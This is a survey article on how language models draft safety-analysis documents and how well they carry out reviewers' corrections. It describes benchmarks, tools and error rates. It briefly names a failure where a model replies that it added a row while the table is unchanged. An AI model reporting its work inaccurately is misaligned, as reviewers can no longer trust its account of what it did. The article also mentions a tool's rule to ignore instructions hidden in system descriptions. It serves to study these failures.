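One expert complained that the model gave a severity of only 5 to a drainage fault that could flood a house, apparently because it had accounted for damage to the product but not to its surroundings. Another could not tell what data the numbers came from. This matters for field-level review because a reviewer who isn't shown the reason for a rating has to work out the rating again instead of checking the reason for mistakes.

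Models do much better when a judgement comes down to checking a fixed limit. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios built from sensor readings. The models were almost always right when a single reading crossed its safety limit, but an ordinary program can do that check too, so engineers have less need of a model for it. When several readings were high at once but each was still below its own limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning. These cases are also harder to score, because no limit has been crossed and the scorer has to judge whether a warning is needed.

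### Descriptions and lists

SAFARI also tests three fields written in prose: the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each answer with the engineers' version and marked it from 1 to 5, and Wu and colleagues rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1. As a check, certified engineers marked 180 outputs, and their rankings correlated closely with the model's, at between 0.81 and 0.95.

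When answering directly, every model scored above 0.95 on the persons at risk. GPT-5.4-mini, which was typical, scored 0.63 on the hazard. On the hazardous event, no model scored above 0.20, equivalent to slightly less than 2 out of 5. These low scores are hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' statement that the models generally did well at generating hazardous events.

The low score fits the other recurring failure, omitted context. The models usually described the malfunction correctly but left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the position of other traffic. Without these details, the reviewer also has less information for checking the controllability rating.

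Some of the omissions may come from the test itself. In the downhill example, the scenario printed by Wu and colleagues includes the 33-metre gap but omits the slope. The model should have included the distance, but it had no information about the slope. The same could happen at a company whose engineers know the test track or plant but forget to describe it to the model. A plain-language correction would then have to supply a missing fact as well as point out an error.

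An AI-drafted safety analysis can closely resemble an expert's and still be mostly invalid. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, vessels and controls. Each model wrote hazard and operability (HAZOP) worksheets from it, and the researchers compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would have been valid at those rates. The safeguards were also unbalanced, with far more procedures for people to follow than other kinds of protection.

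An engineer who received such a worksheet would have to reject most of its scenarios. The worksheet might be more useful as prompts for a fresh analysis than as a draft to correct row by row. The result also shows that automatic scoring can mislead, because anyone who had measured only similarity would have called these drafts good.

The experts in the product study liked the lists better, but they still found serious gaps. The fire extinguisher analysis omitted the pressure vessel, which is so critical that it needs regular third-party inspection. Some entries were in the wrong column. In the hammer table, for instance, an expert pointed out that losing one's grip is the failure and a slippery handle is only one possible cause. Some suggestions were absurd, such as keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers.

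Collier and colleagues also ran the same prompts on ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each model found some failure modes that the others missed, so a merged list would cover more. But merging the lists by hand was very laborious, and each model also contributed some invalid entries.

In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026, and reported similar problems. The recurring ones were missed rare hazards, repetition, generic entries, reliance on unstated assumptions and weak mitigations.

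### Fields that a program can check

Wu and colleagues used the standard's lookup table to derive the integrity level from each model's three ratings, so all the wrong levels in their results come from wrong ratings. Wrong ratings can also produce the right level. If exposure is rated one step too high and controllability one step too low, the sum of the three ratings stays the same, and so does the level. A reviewer who checks only the final level would approve both mistakes.

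Links between fields are harder to check, since a program can confirm that a link exists but not that it makes sense. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which losses each hazard could lead to, using 75 hazard–loss pairs from five systems in the standard STPA handbook. The model found every link in the handbook but also proposed extra ones. For a radiation therapy system, half of its links were not in the handbook. At least one of these was plainly right, although the scoring counted it as an error. It connected needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with the loss called "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", a link the handbook omits.

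One task in drug safety can be scored more exactly. Before developing a drug, toxicologists compare the human protein it will act on with the same protein in animals, partly to decide which species to use in tests. Databases often hold several variants of a protein, so someone must choose the right one for each species. In *TSASSISTANT*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the variants chosen by an AI agent built at Roche with those computational biologists had chosen for 22 drug targets.

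The agent reviewed 135 sequences. For 11 of them it found no suitable protein, which was correct in nine cases and wrong in two. The other 124 compared with the biologists' choices as follows:

| Agent's sequence compared with the biologists' | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 86 | 69.4% |
| At least 97% identical, so unlikely to affect the conclusion | 21 | 16.9% |
| Less than 97% identical | 17 | 13.7% |

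The 17 mismatches had three causes. In several cases, the agent noted in its reasoning that a sequence was probably the wrong variant but accepted it anyway. A reviewer who read the reasoning could catch these quickly. In others, the biologists had used specialised databases that the agent could not access. The rest required unusual expert techniques, such as removing a long end section that the human protein lacks and searching again with the remainder. A reviewer could not detect either of these last two problems from the chosen sequence alone.

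The two wrong rejections show how a fixed rule can pass on an earlier error. A program discarded any candidate whose length differed from the human sequence by more than 20%. The agent had started from the wrong human variant, which was much too long, so the program, working as designed, discarded the correct animal protein in both databases that held it.

These results suggest leaving integrity levels to a program and using the time saved to review the ratings and descriptions. Early in the review, a reviewer should also check the few fields that many others depend on, such as the human sequence.

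### From the first tests to newer models

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) ran one of the first tests of this kind. They described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions about whether a given control action could make the water dangerously hot. The two researchers, both experienced with STPA, then marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

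The best-known result is that 64% of the answers contained something useful. An answer counted if any part of it was useful, so this figure is not an accuracy rate. Only 35% of the words were both correct and useful, and 59% of the answers contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still simple by engineering standards.

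Errors often appeared alongside correct conclusions. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly replied that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but then added that the valve does not affect the water temperature, which is false. A reviewer who checks only the yes or no would miss the false statement, and someone might rely on it later. But Diemert and Weber found that reading the explanations made them think harder about the system, even when the explanations were wrong, so counting correct words may understate the value of a draft.

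Other early studies reached similar conclusions. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyze an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and found the results unreliable without human intervention. In 2024, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA. According to Siddique, about half of the unsafe control actions it identified had to be corrected by an expert. Siddique also cites a 2026 benchmark by Dokas, in which performance varied considerably between categories of hazard.

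Newer models appear to do far better. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA, using almost the same three labels as Diemert and Weber, marked 78% of the control actions and 98% of the scenarios as correct and useful.

The improvement is probably real, but it is smaller than these figures indicate. The annotators graded whole entries, whereas Diemert and Weber graded individual words, including padding. The braking system is also a published example from the STPA handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

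The annotators were lenient, too. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed these instead of the aircraft's brakes. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper defines scenarios that do not pertain to the system as incorrect. If these 22 counted as wrong, the success rate would fall from 98% to 54%.

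SAFARI's models are newer still, and their low scores on ratings show that models' judgement has not improved as much as their ability to write plausible entries. Models released since that test may do better.

### Limits of the scores

Experts disagree with each other as well as with the models. The two engineers who reviewed each SAFARI case agreed on about 90% of the entries, though they probably agreed more often because they were reviewing existing entries rather than writing their own. Even so, their disagreement is too small to explain why the best model, when answering directly, got fewer than half of the integrity levels right. Experts disagreed more in the product study, where every question received at least one "poor" and at least one "excellent".

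Part of this disagreement arises because severity depends on the setting. Siddique gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a clinic where patients cannot move quickly, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not understand a warning. If a test doesn't state the setting, it measures whether the model assumed the same one as the expert.

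The scores are also a poor measure of omissions because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare a draft with. If the experts and the model both miss a hazard, the score does not change. If the model finds a real hazard that the experts missed, a comparison with their list may count it as a mistake. SAFARI avoids the problem by giving the model the malfunction and the driving situation, so it tests how well the model completes a row, not whether it would have identified the row itself. Diemert and Weber likewise supplied the hazards and the guidewords. The experts in the product study could name missing failure modes, but only those that occurred to them while reading the list.

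Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing on unpublished or newly built cases, because models may have learned the published ones in training. SAFARI drew on private industrial records, which was a strength when Wu and colleagues ran their test. They have since made the data available, so a high score from a future model will be harder to interpret.

These studies measure how many errors a draft contains, and a working reviewer would probably catch fewer of them than the scorers did. Diemert and Weber knew they were looking for errors, marked each answer separately and then met to discuss their differences. A reviewer with a deadline and several hundred rows doesn't work this way. The 13 volunteers in the product study had only two products each to assess, but they still found it demanding, and two of them stopped after the first.

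## Safety tools that build in review and correction

Several teams have built tools that draft a safety document and then help an expert review and correct it. The tools split the draft into smaller pieces, check some of it automatically and set points at which the expert steps in. Most of what is known about them comes from their builders' reports, which can show that a design works as intended. But none of the builders discussed here has reported a comparison of reviewers with and without the tool, so these reports cannot show whether the tools help reviewers catch more errors.

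Four of the tools bring the expert in at different points:

| Tool | What the model drafts | Where the expert comes in |
|---|---|---|
| TSAssistant | A drug-safety report | After drafting, one section at a time |
| Open-source STPA framework | Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | Before the first draft and again between steps |
| Constitutional Meta-STPA | A complete STPA | After each step if the user chooses, and to override a blocked export |
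| ValidAItion | Rules for checking railway data | When a rule is new; in a planned version, also to confirm each edit to the data |

### One section at a time

TSAssistant is the Roche system that Zheng and colleagues tested on choosing protein sequences. It drafts a complete target safety assessment, a report on the harm a drug might cause by acting on a particular protein. The user enters the protein and, optionally, the disease and the type of drug. A coordinating program gives each topic, such as genetics or clinical safety, to a separate agent, which searches databases and writes one section with citations. Other agents then use the finished sections to write the synthesis sections, without searching for new evidence. The synthesis includes a table of 15 kinds of toxicity.

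Each agent starts with an empty context, so it does not see the whole report. A fixed dependency graph determines which earlier findings it receives as short summaries. Programs outside the agents check whether the retrieved evidence supports each citation and whether new records contradict earlier ones. The tool also stores every database result with the agent and query that produced it, so a user can trace a finding to its origin.

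The expert reviews the sections separately and can correct one in four ways:

- edit the text directly
- add new information
- upload another source
- ask the responsible agent to revise the section

Adding information and uploading sources are useful when the draft leaves something out. The tool keeps the conversation history, so the expert doesn't have to repeat the background with each request. It also uses past corrections to adapt its searches and prompt templates to the team's conventions. This could reduce repeated work, but a mistaken correction could also affect later drafts without anyone noticing the connection.

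Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewing sections catches mistakes early. For example, if one section wrongly reports what happens to mice that lack the relevant gene, the synthesis will repeat the mistake unless an expert corrects it first. But they also write that review begins after the tool has generated the initial report, which already includes the synthesis, and they do not describe a step that rewrites the synthesis when an earlier section changes. Without such a step, correcting a section would lead to under-editing, where the toxicity table still contains the old finding unless the expert thinks to have it redone. The dependency graph already contains the information needed to warn the expert.

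Two of their tests measured the quality of the drafts. In the first, they generated ten reports on each of 35 proteins and compared the findings. Agreement between runs was above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for most of the 15 kinds of toxicity. In the second, a model judged whether each factual sentence had support. Separate agents that shared summaries did best overall. When a single agent wrote the whole report, the share of supported sentences fell to about 90% in the later sections.

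Neither test would expose a mistake that spreads from one section to later ones. The same mistake can appear in all ten runs, and in the second test a sentence counts as supported if it follows from the summary of an earlier section, even if that section is wrong. Zheng and colleagues also tried 12 correction requests, which improved most of the sentences they changed.

### Between the steps of an STPA

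In the open-source framework built by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, engineers review the model's output before errors can spread to later steps. The model proposes unsafe control actions from the engineers' own hazards and control structure, and the engineers dismiss the wrong ones and add others. The model then writes loss scenarios from the reviewed list, and the engineers review those too. Each unsafe control action can lead to four scenarios, so dismissing a wrong one early can save the engineers from reviewing four later entries. The drawback is that the engineers must be available in the middle of the process as well as at the end.

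The framework also makes the links between fields explicit. It stores each loss, hazard and unsafe control action as a Python object, and a hazard has a field that points to the losses it can cause. In a nuclear example, the hazard "reactor shut down" points to the loss of electrical power generation. If an engineer changes a hazard, a program can follow the links and list everything that depends on it. This is much harder in Word or Excel, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues identify as common tools for STPA.

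The same links can extend into the product's own software. In one example, the program creates a software component only if somebody has assigned it at least one responsibility from the safety analysis. This prevents an empty link, but the responsibility could still be the wrong one.

Because the analysis is a set of text files, a team can keep it under version control, which records who changed which line and when. A reviewer could compare the files before and after a regeneration and see every collateral change, such as the lowered exposure rating in the motorway example.

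However, a link only shows what may need to change. Someone still has to decide whether a corrected hazard makes a particular scenario wrong, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues do not describe a step that automatically reopens dependent entries. They also leave to future work how engineers judge the model's entries.

### Empty slots and a blocked export

Tetteh and colleagues at Iowa State University designed the safeguards in their tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, by applying STPA to the tool itself. For example, they treated sending out a report as a control action that is unsafe if the report still contains unresolved errors, so they added a constraint that blocks distribution until the errors are resolved. They derived similar rules for recording which model produced an analysis and for ignoring instructions hidden in a system description.

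The slots described earlier cover only the control actions that the model has listed, and some models list far more than others. When Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o's analyses averaged 45 slots and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 183. At four slots per action, that is about 11 control actions for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both grids were full, so a reviewer who saw only GPT-4o's could not tell that another model had listed four times as many actions.

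More slots also give the reviewer more to read. At two minutes each, Claude Sonnet 4's 183 slots would take about six hours. A model may also fill a slot simply because it is there. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots with unsafe control actions and marked none as not applicable. All of these may be real hazards, but the slots make it easier for a model to add a weak entry than to leave one out.

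A "not applicable" label can also hide a technical failure. In the same five-model test, DeepSeek-V3 returned broken answers for eight slots, and the tool recorded them as not applicable so the run could continue. The tool logs these cases, but a reviewer who didn't check the log might take the label as a judgement that no hazard existed.

Eight validators, which are fixed programs rather than models, then check the finished analysis. Among other things, they check that each entry includes its confidence and evidence, that cited standards appear on a reference list, and that each safety constraint names who is responsible and contains something measurable. They also flag vague words such as "adequate" and claims that the analysis is complete. For unintended braking, the constraint "the brake module shall release the pressure in a timely manner" would fail, while "the brake module shall release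 the pressure within 200 milliseconds" would pass, even if 200 milliseconds were too slow to prevent a crash. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to look for poor wording but still has to judge the engineering.

If any errors remain, the tool does not produce a PDF or email the analysis. It still writes the working files, because the engineer needs them to fix the errors. An engineer can override this block by giving a written reason, which the tool saves word for word. The tool accepts any text, however, so an engineer in a hurry could type "approved" and continue.

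A larger gap is that the block depends only on the validators. In the tool's interactive mode, an engineer can review, add and revise entries after every step. The tool's instructions also tell the model to ask what to add, remove or expand. But the tool also has a batch mode that runs without anyone present, so an analysis that passes the validators can go out as a PDF without anyone having read it. To prevent rubber-stamping, the block would also have to require some evidence of review, such as a decision on each entry.

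The tool keeps two records. One lists the settings for the run, including the model and the version of its instructions. The other adds a line for each call to the model, with the time and a hash of the prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text. An auditor who has a copy of the text can use the hash to check that nobody changed it, but can't recover the text from the hash alone. The tool saves full texts only if the user asks for them. The fields that Tetteh and colleagues list for these two files cover the model and the settings, and the only human decision they mention saving there is the reason for an override, although they describe the result as a record of who decided what.

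The tool can also run several models on the same system and show the engineer where their outputs disagree. It matches entries by the words they share, so two differently worded descriptions of the same hazard can look like a disagreement. Measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints was 43 to 61 percentage points lower with this method than with matching by meaning. A reviewer would therefore have to check many disagreements that were only differences in wording.

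Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool's output on 20 requests they wrote to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a standard or skipping a type of unsafe action. The tool's 21 principles for writing an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list of AI principles made almost no difference. The researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, and practising safety engineers have not yet scored the same responses. The result supports giving a model specific instructions for the task, but the study didn't test whether engineers reviewing the output would find the remaining errors.

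### A solver between the model and the data

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for railways. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about each line, such as speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises (track transponders that send information to passing trains). Errors in this data can make a train behave unsafely even if its software is correct. ValidAItion, a project at the French company CLEARSY, checks the data against rules written in the mathematical language of B, a notation based on set theory and logic. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A program called a solver checks every relevant pair and reports any that are too close.

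The part that CLEARSY has built uses Anthropic's Claude to draft the rules and some of the software that prepares the data, and a person reviews every draft. CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review each rule, and now applies this requirement to rules written by a model. Lecomte and Germain list eight kinds of item to review, each with a named type of reviewer, a reference to check it against and grounds for rejection. For instance, a reviewer must reject a rule if it covers more or less than the clause it came from. The review is still under way, and Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers have rejected.

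They ran 42 of the 82 rules on a dataset containing planted violations. Seven rules found violations, 28 passed and seven had nothing to check. The solver reports this last result separately instead of counting it as a pass. Other tools could usefully do the same, so that a safety document with no entries for wet roads is not marked as passing a check on those entries. Three further rules passed on a first realistic database, which CLEARSY had made for training and demonstrations.

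Each of the seven failures matched a planted violation, but Lecomte and Germain do not give the total number planted, so the catch rate cannot be calculated. The dataset tested the solver, but a similar one could test whether reviewers with the solver's report find more violations than reviewers without it.

In the best-documented case of the system stopping a bad draft, the simulator rejected a scenario that Claude had written with valid syntax. According to Lecomte and Germain, the file lacked two checksums, which are codes the simulator uses to verify a file. The rejection kept an invalid file out of the project, but it is weak evidence that the system would stop a dangerous one.

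Using a model to edit the railway data itself is so far only a proposed design. A signalling engineer would ask in ordinary words for a change, such as an adjustment to a gradient. The model would look up the data and propose an edit, and the solver would check the affected rules before the system committed it. The engineer would then get an explanation and confirm the change, and a log would record each proposal with the solver's result. Claude can already read and edit entries in the simulator's database through a controlled interface, but it cannot yet call the solver.

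To make this fast enough, CLEARSY would also need to recheck only the rules that an edit affects. Each rule took 7 to 11 seconds in the first test, so running all 82 after every correction would take roughly 10 to 15 minutes.

This order has a clear advantage over checking a finished document, since an edit that breaks a rule never enters the data. But the system can catch only the errors its rules cover. The researchers extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. The system can check 43 of these, and the researchers had written 22 of those 43. The other 60 rules in the set of 82 come from engineering practice and checks on the data's consistency. An edit can also satisfy every rule and still be false, for example by moving a balise to a permitted position where no balise stands.

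The rules can also be wrong. Some of Claude's drafts were too broad, and others confused a position on one piece of track with a position on the whole line. The expert's main task therefore becomes reading the rules instead of the data. This saves work because one reviewed rule can check thousands of entries on many lines, but a mistake the reviewer misses will affect every entry the rule checks.

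Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) remove the expert from the correction loop. In their system, FORGE, a model writes Java code for safety-critical machines, and three verification programs check it. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt, and the developer never reads the mathematical models behind the checks. All 15 runs on three example systems ended with fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. This works because the verifiers can detect failures. Most fields in a hazard table have no such verifier. For example, no program can confirm that drivers will brake in time. FORGE also starts from written requirements, so if they omit a hazard, the code can pass every check and still be unsafe.

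### Threat models and safety cases

Similar loops exist for software threat models, which list how an attacker could harm a system. In June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a preview of a tool that drafts them from design documents or source code (AWS, 2026). Each threat has separate fields, including its severity, source, impact and affected assets. According to its user guide, reviewers can edit these fields and add threats, which appear in the same list as the model's. This gives reviewers an obvious place to put a missing threat but doesn't help them notice one.

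Threat Designer, an earlier AWS project, is closer to the full cycle of draft, correction and regeneration. According to its project description, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, users can edit the results and then replay the analysis based on their edits and additional input. The model works through the system's assets, then its data flows, then the threats. Slides from AWS (2025) show that a replay retrieves some saved results instead of redoing all the work. Any saved part should stay unchanged, which limits unintended changes, but it could become out of date if it depends on something the user has edited.

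*TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method, treats everything a model writes as a candidate until someone has reviewed it. Every part of the system description must link to a source or be labelled as inferred by the model. An inferred component can look exactly like a documented one, so the label helps reviewers tell them apart, and a reviewer with little time could check the inferred parts first. The method also leaves severity to people, on the grounds that models are unreliable at judging it, which is consistent with the poor ratings in the SAFARI test.

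*SmartGSN* (2024) describes a tool that drafts a safety case's argument from a standard pattern and lets the user refine it. *GroundWork* (2026) handles changes in a more controlled way, though for arguments in general. It lets a person mark part of an argument as confirmed. It also stores a model's proposal separately from the argument and adds it only if the person accepts it. In a safety case, this would stop new AI-written evidence from supporting a claim before anyone had examined it.

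### Choosing what to review, lock and record

The tools differ most in how much a reviewer approves at once. A TSAssistant section can contain dozens of claims, so a reviewer may approve it after checking only the most interesting ones. Approving each claim separately would make it clearer what the reviewer had checked, but it would take much longer, and the reviewer might start approving claims out of habit. As a compromise, a tool could require separate decisions only for fields that many others depend on, such as a hazard's severity, and let the reviewer approve less important text in larger blocks.

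None of the four main tools' builders describes a lock that stops the model from changing a field an expert has approved. A lock would prevent collateral change, whereas comparing versions only reveals it afterwards. But a simple lock would also cause under-editing. If an expert had approved integrity level D in the braking row and a colleague later corrected controllability to C2, the lock would keep the D even though it should become C. The approach in *GroundWork* avoids both problems, because the model could propose the new level and the approved one would remain until a person accepted the change. If the level follows from a table, a program could propose it without a model.

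Reviewers also need to see where a field came from as they judge it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a format for medical devices in which each entry would contain the model's statement, the source documents and their versions, the reasoning, the assumptions and any warnings about weak support. The researchers have not yet built the system, and experiments would still be needed to test whether such warnings help reviewers find errors.

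The same format has the most detailed record of human decisions. It would store whether the reviewer accepted, rejected, edited, merged or split an entry, along with a short reason for important decisions and a history of later changes. In one example, a software update changes the alarm on an infusion pump, and the model generates an entry for a new hazardous situation in which a late alarm leaves a patient with too little medicine. The reviewer merges it with an existing entry and notes that the update adds a new cause and affects an earlier test. If the alarm changes again, the next reviewer can see why there is only one entry and which test to repeat.

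## Tests of whether models carry out a correction given in words

Models usually make the change a reviewer asks for in words, but they are less reliable at updating other fields that depend on it. Researchers have tested this on office files, travel plans and research papers rather than hazard tables. The percentages may therefore not hold for safety work, but the same kinds of error can occur there.

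### From a sentence to a corrected table

Suppose a reviewer reads the row about sudden braking on a motorway and writes, "This hazard also applies when the car is towing." The correct result is probably a new row with its own ratings. Towing is less common than ordinary driving, so the new row might be S3, E3 and C3, which add up to 9 and give level C. The original row still gives D, so the safety goal stays at D. But someone has to recheck any requirement or test that assumes a car without a trailer.

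A model can fail at each step between the sentence and the corrected table:

| Step | Correct result | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the field | The model goes to unintended deceleration | It adds towing to unintended acceleration, the next hazard in the table |
| Interpret the instruction | It adds a situation and keeps the old one | It replaces the motorway situation, so the ordinary case disappears |
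| Make the change | It writes a complete new row | It replies that it has added the row, but the table is the same as before |
| Update what depends on the change | It revises the affected requirements and tests | The braking tests still cover only cars without trailers |
| Ask if the instruction is unclear | It asks whether the trailer has its own brakes | It assumes that the trailer does and rates controllability too favourably |

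Small failure rates at each step add up. If a model got each of the first four steps right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, it would carry out only about 81% of corrections correctly.

### Required updates and protected content

OfficeEditBench tests most of these steps on ordinary office files. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave three AI products (WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex) 170 tasks that required changes to existing spreadsheets, slides or documents. For each task, they specified what the product had to change and what it had to leave alone.

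In one task, the user corrects California's electricity total for January from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The product must change the workbook, a chart in the slides and the conclusions that rest on the figure. It must not touch the raw records, the other states or the other months. All three products passed this task, which means that they satisfied every check. Their overall pass rates were:

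| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50): a small change to one file | 86% | 58% | 84% |
| Medium (70): business edits, some across linked files | 53% | 50% | 63% |
| Hard (50): a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a document together | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the hard tasks, the products returned a full set of readable files at least 92% of the time, so a file that opens normally is weak evidence that the edit is complete.

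All-or-nothing scoring makes results on the hard tasks look worse than average scores would. Most hard tasks involved between 34 and 63 checks. A product with a 95% chance of passing each of 50 checks, independently of the others, would pass only about 8% of such tasks. But the three products were far below that level, with average scores between 35 and 44 out of 100 for the required updates, and none of them made every required update on any hard task.

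WorkBuddy's medium tasks include a clear case of under-editing. A user redefined a delayed flight as one at least 15 minutes late. WorkBuddy changed the rule, but the summary and timeline still described a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time.

In another case, WorkBuddy gave the correct average but, according to the person who ran the test, replaced the formula with a fixed number. The average therefore no longer updated when the source data changed, which would cause under-editing later. In a third case, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice. This is a collateral change, and in a safety requirement a lost condition could matter more than a wrong number.

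Of the 33 medium tasks that WorkBuddy failed, 25 had a gap in the required updates, 22 had a problem with protected content, and 14 had both.

Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. Codex made every requested change in the easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. Doubao passed 28 of the 30 easy tasks on spreadsheets and documents but only one of the 20 on slides. When a slide deck failed a check of its structure, the scoring program failed the later checks too, so some of the content may have been right. In one medium task, Codex put the exact approved total in a chart, but the program rejected it because the reference answer was rounded.

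No independent experts have judged whether the rejected files were acceptable. The table is not a fair ranking because Wu and Wu did not match the number of attempts or the working time across products. The 50 hard tasks reuse four sets of source files, so a few awkward files could have affected many results.

### Changes the reviewer did not name

Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested models on documents made of named fields, which are closer to a hazard table. In one example, a user tells a model to book a flight two days after a trip begins, a hotel three days after, and so on, then changes the start date. The model has to move every date that depends on the start date and leave the rest alone.

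Kikuta gave six models 120 documents with about 10, 50 or 100 fields and counted a revision as complete only if the final document matched the reference. The models completed between 68.3% and 93% of the revisions. Most errors were missed updates rather than unnecessary ones.

The models did better when they could see the conversation as well as the document. For the largest Qwen model, completion rose from 81.7% with the document alone to 90.3% with both. The document contained the dates, but only the conversation showed which dates depended on the start date. A hazard table has the same weakness if it stores the safety goal's level but not the rows the level came from.

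Completion also rose, by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points, when a model generated four revisions and the same model chose the best one. When a program instead kept only the changes that appeared in all five revisions, completion fell by 13 to 21 points, because the rule discarded correct updates that were missing from some revisions. A tool designer might choose that rule to prevent unwanted changes and end up with more under-editing.

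These results probably overstate how well the models carry out corrections. A model wrote the conversations, and Kikuta designed the cases so that each had one right answer. Engineers reviewing a hazard table may disagree about whether a correction should affect another row.

Models find it harder to update text that depends on a changed value without repeating it. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) changed one fact in each of a set of synthetic research papers, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, and had a model revise the sentences that relied on it. Models nearly always updated sentences that repeated the number. When sentences referred to the fact indirectly, for example by calling the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling", five systems updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of them. The best system, a version of Claude Opus, fell from 70.5% to 55.5% when it had to write a plan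 first.

An average over all the sentences would hide this problem. On a second set of papers that mixed easy and hard sentences, a program that only replaced words and numbers scored 75%, and the language models scored 77% to 90%. When a rating in a safety document changes to C2, the integrity level is easy to update, but a later paragraph that still calls sudden braking "a situation no following driver could escape" is much easier to miss.

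One way to find such passages is to map the dependencies before editing. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editor that builds a graph of a document's parts and uses it to retrieve the parts an edit may affect. According to Kikuta, the graph includes both explicit references and links that a model infers from meaning. A reviewer would still need to check the inferred links.

### How specific the correction is

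Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a more specific correction helps. They took answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and planted one error in each. Some errors reversed a cause and its effect, and others removed an essential detail. A model then revised the answer after receiving different amounts of help:

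| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained much more from specific feedback. Even Gemini 3 Flash failed to fix 4.4% of the errors when the feedback contained the solution. At that rate, about two of every 50 corrections to a hazard table would fail.

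Gemini could find most of these errors without help because they contradicted facts it had learned or could infer. It could not infer that a company's test drivers avoided a collision, so a correction that supplies such a fact probably helps more than this table suggests.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that another model could not reliably identify the corrected answer as the better one. They selected cases in which Gemini had fixed the error with feedback but not without it, then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two answers. It chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The model was much more reliable when it was given the correction and had to judge whether the new answer included it. Those judgements agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A tool should therefore check for the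 specific change the reviewer requested, instead of having a model judge whether the new version is better.

On feedback from real conversations, however, the same kind of check agreed poorly with people's judgments (kappa 0.24). Real feedback often does not state the solution, so the checking model has less to compare.

Older models sometimes failed to use correct feedback even after many attempts. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten tries at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model, given the correct solution, explained the mistake. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. For Claude 3.7, the strongest model tested, failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending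 on the subject and whether the model used extended reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause but found no clear link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the length of the reasoning required. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to their first choice even after being told it was wrong.

The feedback in that study left out the final answer, whereas a safety engineer can write "make controllability C2". The experiment is closer to a case where a reviewer explains why C3 is too pessimistic and expects the model to choose the new rating. It is safer to include both the value and the reason in the correction.

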